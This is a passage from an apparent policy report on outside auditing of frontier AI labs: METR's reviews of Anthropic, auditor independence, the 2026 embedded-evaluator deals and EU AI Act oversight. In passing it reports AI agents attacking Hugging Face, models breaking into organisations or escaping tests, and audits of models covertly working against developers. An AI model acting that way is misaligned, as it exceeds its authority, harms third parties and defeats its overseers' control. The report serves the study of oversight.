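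METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work required, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company could automate its research without telling anyone.

It is useful for auditors to assess a developer's conclusion separately from the argument published for it. If METR had reported only that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, readers would not have learned that the published argument was inadequate.

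Alongside its original review, METR published an updated version of *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report, including correcting the miscounted answer. In August, Anthropic also announced a new threshold for automated AI research and changes to how it would redact and review risk reports. The August changes came after METR's criticism, but that doesn't show that METR caused them.

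### Seeing more and publishing less

METR had much more access for one of its two reviews of the August report than for the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on models pursuing the wrong goals in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. The blogger thezvi, apparently summarizing this review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

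METR had much deeper access for the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing the company's researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But Anthropic believed those models had not reached its early warning threshold, while METR thought they might have crossed it.

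Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger becomes serious.

METR estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was test scores, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

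Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is far more than the twofold increase in overall progress, although the two figures measure different things. The gap supports METR's earlier caution about relying on staff surveys.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers could not check much of its reasoning and had to trust its judgement about what the redacted evidence meant. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

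Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies to accelerate too. This concern is reasonable, but redactions give the company being examined a lot of control over which arguments the public can test. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report from Anthropic within weeks, with the company's own analysis and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

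In a separate arrangement, Anthropic agreed to let six METR staff work as embedded evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

### Government testers and the role of outside assessment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that acts as an outside evaluator, tests what models can do and tries to defeat their safeguards. It can share its findings with the company and with ministers, who may then change policy. Like its American counterpart, it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it cannot require a company to provide a model, and it cannot block a release.

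The institute does not depend on developers for income, and it can draw on government expertise in areas such as national security. Developers may also be more open with a tester that has no power to punish them. But the institute needs their goodwill to keep its access, and a developer can launch a model even if the institute has serious concerns.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, holds that outside assessment complements a company's internal processes but doesn't replace them. Companies that would be assessed have an obvious interest in this view, but METR's experience partly supports it. METR's reviews depended on Anthropic's tests, records and staff, and no outsider could have produced all of that evidence alone. METR also caught a counting error and a gap in the argument that Anthropic's own process had missed.

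Calling outside assessment a complement does not settle what should happen when the auditor and the developer disagree. Anthropic had judged that its models had not reached a certain threshold, but in November METR thought they plausibly had crossed it. The threshold was part of Anthropic's own policy, so METR could publish its disagreement but could not require the company to act on it.

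## Can auditors be independent of the companies they examine?

METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic partly because Anthropic had promised in October not to veto METR's reports. But Anthropic had also chosen METR and decided what METR's staff could see. Even an auditor with honest staff and no financial stake in a developer may depend on that developer for its next audit.

### Five decisions that create influence

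An auditor's independence depends largely on who selects it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who can edit its report and who can end its contract. If the examined company has any of these powers, it can influence the result without asking for favourable treatment.

A company that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so auditors gain business from a reputation for leniency. An auditor that needs the fee also has a reason to keep the client happy. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

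A company can keep a problem out of the report by excluding it from the audit's scope, for instance by limiting a review of Larch to the public chatbot.

A company with the right to edit an auditor's report can remove the evidence that makes a criticism convincing, even if it leaves the criticism in. A company that can end the contract can stop an awkward inquiry, and an auditor who fears this may soften the inquiry to avoid it. Short contracts create a similar pressure because the auditor will soon need another one.

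Auditors need access as well as money. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies provide it with access and tokens (the units in which developers measure use of a model). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind two new California laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators felt they needed to be careful if they wanted companies to invite them back.

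METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, have described a similar pressure in their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reuters reports that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

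### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the examined company loses most of this influence. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where the most polluting plants must submit a yearly audit.

Each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported the results to the regulator. The regulator already certified auditors and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

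The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

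Under the old system, auditors reported that roughly 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but re-checks found that only 56% were. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Under the old system, auditors seem to have cheated by reporting levels of particulates (fine particles in smoke) just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. They placed 73% of plants in that range, but re-checks found only 19% there. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so the reform reduced false reporting but did not end it.

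Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings normally vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

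Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. But that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop plants from seeking out a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own.

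### What carries over to frontier AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that changing the terms of an audit can change what the same auditor reports. Certification and rotation had not kept auditors honest in Gujarat, so licensing AI auditors may not be enough if developers still choose and pay them. Enforcement also mattered, because owners had reason to fear an accurate report after the regulator cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

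The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to AI evaluation. Auditors there invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence about the main AI evaluators. In May, METR (2026) published a criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, even though it relied on Anthropic for access. That reliance is more likely to affect which questions METR can ask and how it words the answers.

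Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing much the same job. Only a few organisations can examine frontier AI, and they specialise. SecureBio, for instance, works on biological risks, but a random draw could assign it to look for hidden goals. The same few evaluators would also repeatedly examine the same few developers, which would give them a reason to protect the relationship even if neither side had chosen the other.

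Audits are easier to re-check when they measure a physical quantity. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney with the same method. A second AI auditor could rerun Larch's hacking tasks if the developer had kept the version that the first auditor tested. But deciding whether Larch has a hidden aim takes some judgement, and two competent teams could disagree without either being biased. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with the second team, which could discourage unusual but correct findings.

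Every re-check would also give another group access to the developer's secrets. An AI inspector might need the model's training records, whereas the inspectors in Gujarat needed a sample of smoke or wastewater.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. He wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

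By mid-November the two companies had announced six arrangements. The table covers the five decisions and includes planned lengths where the parties have given them. "Not reported" means that public accounts of the arrangement do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who selected | Who pays | Scope and access | Control over publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty** (September) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Tests of models, their aims and safeguards; employee-like access planned, details unsettled | Rules unsettled at the announcement | Not reported |
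| **Anthropic and METR** (October) | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Risks, incidents and practices; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | Not reported |
| **OpenAI and Apollo Research** (November) | OpenAI | Not reported | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers; OpenAI pre-approves staff contacts | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material; staff remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Not reported; four months planned |
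| **OpenAI and METR** (November) | OpenAI | METR, which takes no payment from developers | One large training run; METR sets priorities within it | Not reported | Not reported |
| **OpenAI and Transluce** (November) | OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training; selected models and staff | No public results on internal-only models | Not reported; six weeks planned |
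| **OpenAI and Goodfire** (November) | OpenAI | Not reported | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through the model's internal workings | Goodfire will publish some findings; terms not reported | Not reported |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's six embedded staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR may say whether it thinks redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal what they cover. But even limited redaction rights can affect a lot of evidence, as they did in METR's November assessment of automated research.

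Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But banks don't choose their examiners, and large banks usually have more than six. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews part of a risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Building trust in stages is understandable when a leak could be dangerous, but SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand its rights.

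Faculty has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for its work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic also has a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's owner, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them. Faculty may still be frank, but doing so could endanger its owner's partnership with Anthropic as well as its own evaluation contract.

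### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

OpenAI's four agreements give assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

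Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

According to Apollo's statement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a manager had ignored an alarm. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, but it also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence about its own conduct.

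The terms do bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, although OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but pointed out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider with an employee's access could have looked into that. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This may well happen, but the November terms do not amount to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised.

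### The dispute over publication

Before these agreements, the companies and evaluators argued over who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still asking for strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One person said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

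OpenAI had not followed that practice when METR and Redwood reviewed its internal monitoring over the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose those redactions independently. They expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's terms in November provided for more.

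The companies mainly feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. But commercially valuable information may also be necessary for judging risk. If a new training method makes Larch much more capable, for example, evaluators who leave the method out of their report may be unable to explain why the danger has increased.

Evaluators can partly address this by saying whether redactions affect their conclusions, without revealing what they contain. METR did this in its pilot assessment of four developers, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers must still trust METR's judgement, but they can tell which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see.

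### Employees who talk to evaluators

That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (2026) that they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

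The public evidence does not show which account is right. The companies have legitimate reasons to restrict some information, and an employee who shares it, even with an evaluator, may be breaking a reasonable rule. But the dispute could discourage staff from speaking. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

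This makes the rules on contact more important. An employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo may first have to tell OpenAI about the conversation. METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, which would lower the risk for the employee. OpenAI could still protect its secrets by restricting what Apollo publishes from an interview, without knowing whom Apollo interviewed.

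### Possible remedies

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests this could help. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

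METR's experience shows the limits of this remedy. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still has to negotiate for access. An auditor's choice of donors can also raise doubts about its independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A pool that companies fund voluntarily would have another weakness, since they could stop contributing after a critical report.

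A more direct remedy would be for a public body, rather than the company, to choose the auditor. If the company also could not dismiss the auditor, the auditor would no longer risk losing the job over a critical finding. The policy group Fathom has proposed a weaker measure: government licensing of independent verifiers. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the plants could still choose which one to hire.

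Officials who assign auditors might choose a team that lacks the right expertise or that the company does not trust with its secrets. Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A public body could reduce the risk of assigning an unsuitable team by choosing from a list of vetted specialists and letting the company object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk. It would probably have to build that list before it could assign auditors at random.

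A third remedy is to ban auditors from doing other business with their clients. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter proposing that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. US law already restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and California has independence rules for AI auditors.

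A strict ban on business ties between auditors and developers would probably exclude Accenture while its joint business group with Anthropic exists. The ban would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also keep a firm with about 799,000 employees out of a field in which METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Most of Accenture's employees are not AI safety specialists, so the loss would be smaller than the difference in headcount implies. Still, the firms that could expand the field fastest often already sell services to developers.

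Some measures against leaks could make evaluators less independent. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to carry secrets between rivals. But if the rule applied to whole organisations and not just individual staff, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for access, and METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI as it does now.

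The last remedy is to inspect the auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of US public companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It decides who can perform these audits, investigates auditors and imposes fines. A similar body for AI could examine a sample of completed audits. Its inspectors might compare an auditor's full report with the public summary and ask why a finding that was serious in the report appeared as mild in the summary.

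Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that re-checking auditors' work improves reporting. Auditors under Gujarat's old system became more accurate after a recent re-check at one of the plants they audited. But the researchers did not regard Sarbanes-Oxley as a fundamental change to auditors' incentives, and Congress did not adopt the mandatory auditor rotation that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported. An inspectorate that re-checked AI audits would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers. It could limit leaks by reading records on the developer's premises. Without agreed standards for what an AI audit should contain, though, inspectors who disagreed with an auditor would often have only their own judgement to rely on.

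## What does EU law assign to developers, evaluators and the regulator?

European Union law supplies some of the standards that AI auditing lacks, including when outsiders should test a frontier model and what the developer must report. It also gives a public authority the power to intervene. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models with equivalent capabilities. The Commission's AI Office oversees these developers.

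Article 55(1) of the Act requires the developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a voluntary guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten detailed commitments.

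### One model's route through the Act

Suppose the developer of Larch, the fictional model, has signed the Code and plans to sell Larch in Europe. In March, while Larch is still in training, the company realises that the model will pass the threshold and notifies the Commission under Article 52(1), so the AI Office learns of Larch months before customers do. The company must approve its safety framework within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

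The developer then assesses the model's risks itself under Article 55(1). During training, it runs light tests at points chosen in advance, such as when the computing power used reaches set amounts. Before launch, it must complete a full assessment covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, allowing a margin for error. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code requires the company to justify its criteria but sets no maximum level of risk.

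The company explains its decision in a Model Report, the Code's version of a risk report. The Code cites Articles 55(1) and 56(5) for this report. The report must include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument would no longer hold. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so the regulator should see much of what companies have removed from public reports.

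The company sends the AI Office the report at launch and doesn't need the Office's approval. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its main justification.

Article 55(1) also requires the developer to report serious incidents after launch. If Larch broke into another company's servers, its developer would have five days to send an initial report. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

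These periods begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that is slow to understand its own logs, as OpenAI was before its July audit, could report late without hiding anything. Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, so signatories must keep track of it beforehand.

### When outsiders must test the model

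As part of each full risk assessment, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and only has to explain its choice to the AI Office. The Code also doesn't specify how much paid work would amount to financial dependence, so it is debatable whether a firm such as Faculty, whose owner has a wider partnership with Anthropic, would qualify as independent.

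The terms of access are more generous than those many evaluators have had in practice. Where appropriate, evaluators get access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, so the three weeks Larch's evaluator had would probably be too short.

A developer can skip outside testing in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose the company makes Larch Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of Larch. It can claim the exemption for cyberattacks if it meets all three of these conditions:

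- It foresees no materially different way in which Mini could contribute to a cyberattack.
- Mini scores no higher than Larch on relevant light tests, apart from differences too small to matter.
- It knows of no difference between the models, such as a weaker filter or a new tool, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must make this comparison separately for each risk, so Mini might qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but not on manipulation. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means it built the model itself. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. Those older models may never have had an outside evaluation, but the exemption is little help to a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

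The other exemption applies when the developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without outside tests, but it must count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exemption makes sense while so few organisations can do the work, because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise block every launch. But a developer might be tempted to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The developer would have to justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office could challenge it, though probably after the launch.

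Outside testing continues after release. Unless a model is similarly safe, the Code's signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two terms don't conflict, because the Code's provision covers models already on the market, but they show that outsiders have much more freedom after a launch.

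### When the report must change

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in the report has come true.
- The model has gained abilities or tools, or people have begun to use it in a materially different way.
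- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. If something else triggers this work, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to do it. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is similarly safe.

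Under the Code, Larch's developer would almost certainly have to reassess the model before making its September changes, which included adding a web browser. It could reuse the parts of the July assessment that still applied. For any risk on which the September version was no longer similarly safe, it would need new tests by outsiders, who would examine that version before users did.

This depends on the developer recognising that a change is material, because the developer makes the first judgement. Adding a browser is an easy case because the Code mentions access to additional tools. A series of small adjustments, each harmless by itself, would be harder to judge.

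### What signing the Code changes

Developers must comply with the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. As of January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed the Code, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had breached the Act.

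A developer that hasn't signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 55(1) and must convince the Commission that it meets them by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes those means only as "other appropriate methods". Meta, for example, could present its own tests, security measures and incident procedures but would have to explain why they were adequate, whereas a signatory can point to a specific measure in the Code.

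It is less clear whether a company that hasn't signed the Code must use outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. But the detailed requirement for external testing is in the Code. Article 55(1) of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and a company that relied on its own testers could argue it had met that duty.

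In practice, the Code may influence even companies that refused to sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, a company that doesn't sign avoids a public commitment but still has to answer many of the same questions.

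### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The table compares each power with its known use.

| Power | Article of the AI Act | Known use by early December 2026 |
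|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Requests to about 30 companies in August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | 92 | None reported |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None reported |
| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 | None reported |

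A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that one set, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Another, on copyright and training data, went to about 20. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The Office enclosed guidance on conducting external evaluations.

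Public pressure increased after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers "to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

Accounts differ on when the Commission formally asked about these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a mid-October Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them requests. In November, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on November 6. The October report may describe the broader requests from August.

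Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture. By then, all the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

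The Commission may also lack authority over some of these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, but a Commission official said it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

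The official's reading has some logic, since a model that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a test. But the exemption is meant to keep research unregulated, and a developer could argue that an accident during research is still research. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk and track incidents throughout a model's life, including before launch, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law's reach, so it won't settle the dispute. If the sceptics are right, the Commission would be least able to use its strongest powers during internal testing, when outsiders know the least about a model.

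### A regulator that starts from the developer's evidence

The Act gives the Commission the final say, but most of the Commission's initial evidence comes from the companies it regulates. Supporters can argue that this division uses the expertise developers already have. The Code makes developers put their reasoning in writing, and the AI Office can then look for weak points without repeating every test. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

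The AI Office could hardly do all of this testing itself. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had 40 staff working on AI safety, a figure from before August 2026. That is about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, if those staff did nothing else. By comparison, METR alone planned to place six people inside Anthropic.

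The Commission can also call on a Scientific Panel, which it appointed in June and which consists of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Most members have university jobs, so the panel adds specialist advice more than full-time inspectors.

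Critics can reply that this arrangement makes the regulator depend on developers at almost every step. The developer defines acceptable risk, chooses the outside evaluator, decides whether a model is similarly safe and judges whether a change is material. The AI Office can question each decision, but only after noticing that something is wrong. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

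She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This is a harder problem than dishonesty, because the threat of a fine can discourage a company from hiding an incident but cannot make it report one it has not noticed. The threat does give the company a reason to improve its monitoring if it expects someone else to find what it missed.

The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from businesses that build on the models, which could bring in evidence that developers don't control. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission could also select the experts itself, so the developer couldn't pick a friendly evaluator. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since August 10 and cover technical access to the model, the selection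 of experts and the developer's right to respond to preliminary findings.

Testing the model would still not show the AI Office how the company decided to launch it. The Office would need internal records for that, and it would have to know which ones to request.

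## How do American laws and voluntary agreements divide oversight?

No federal authority in the United States has powers over frontier AI comparable to those of the European Commission, which can demand a developer's records and order the developer to withdraw a model. State laws and voluntary federal commitments provide some oversight, but most of them leave the main decisions to developers.

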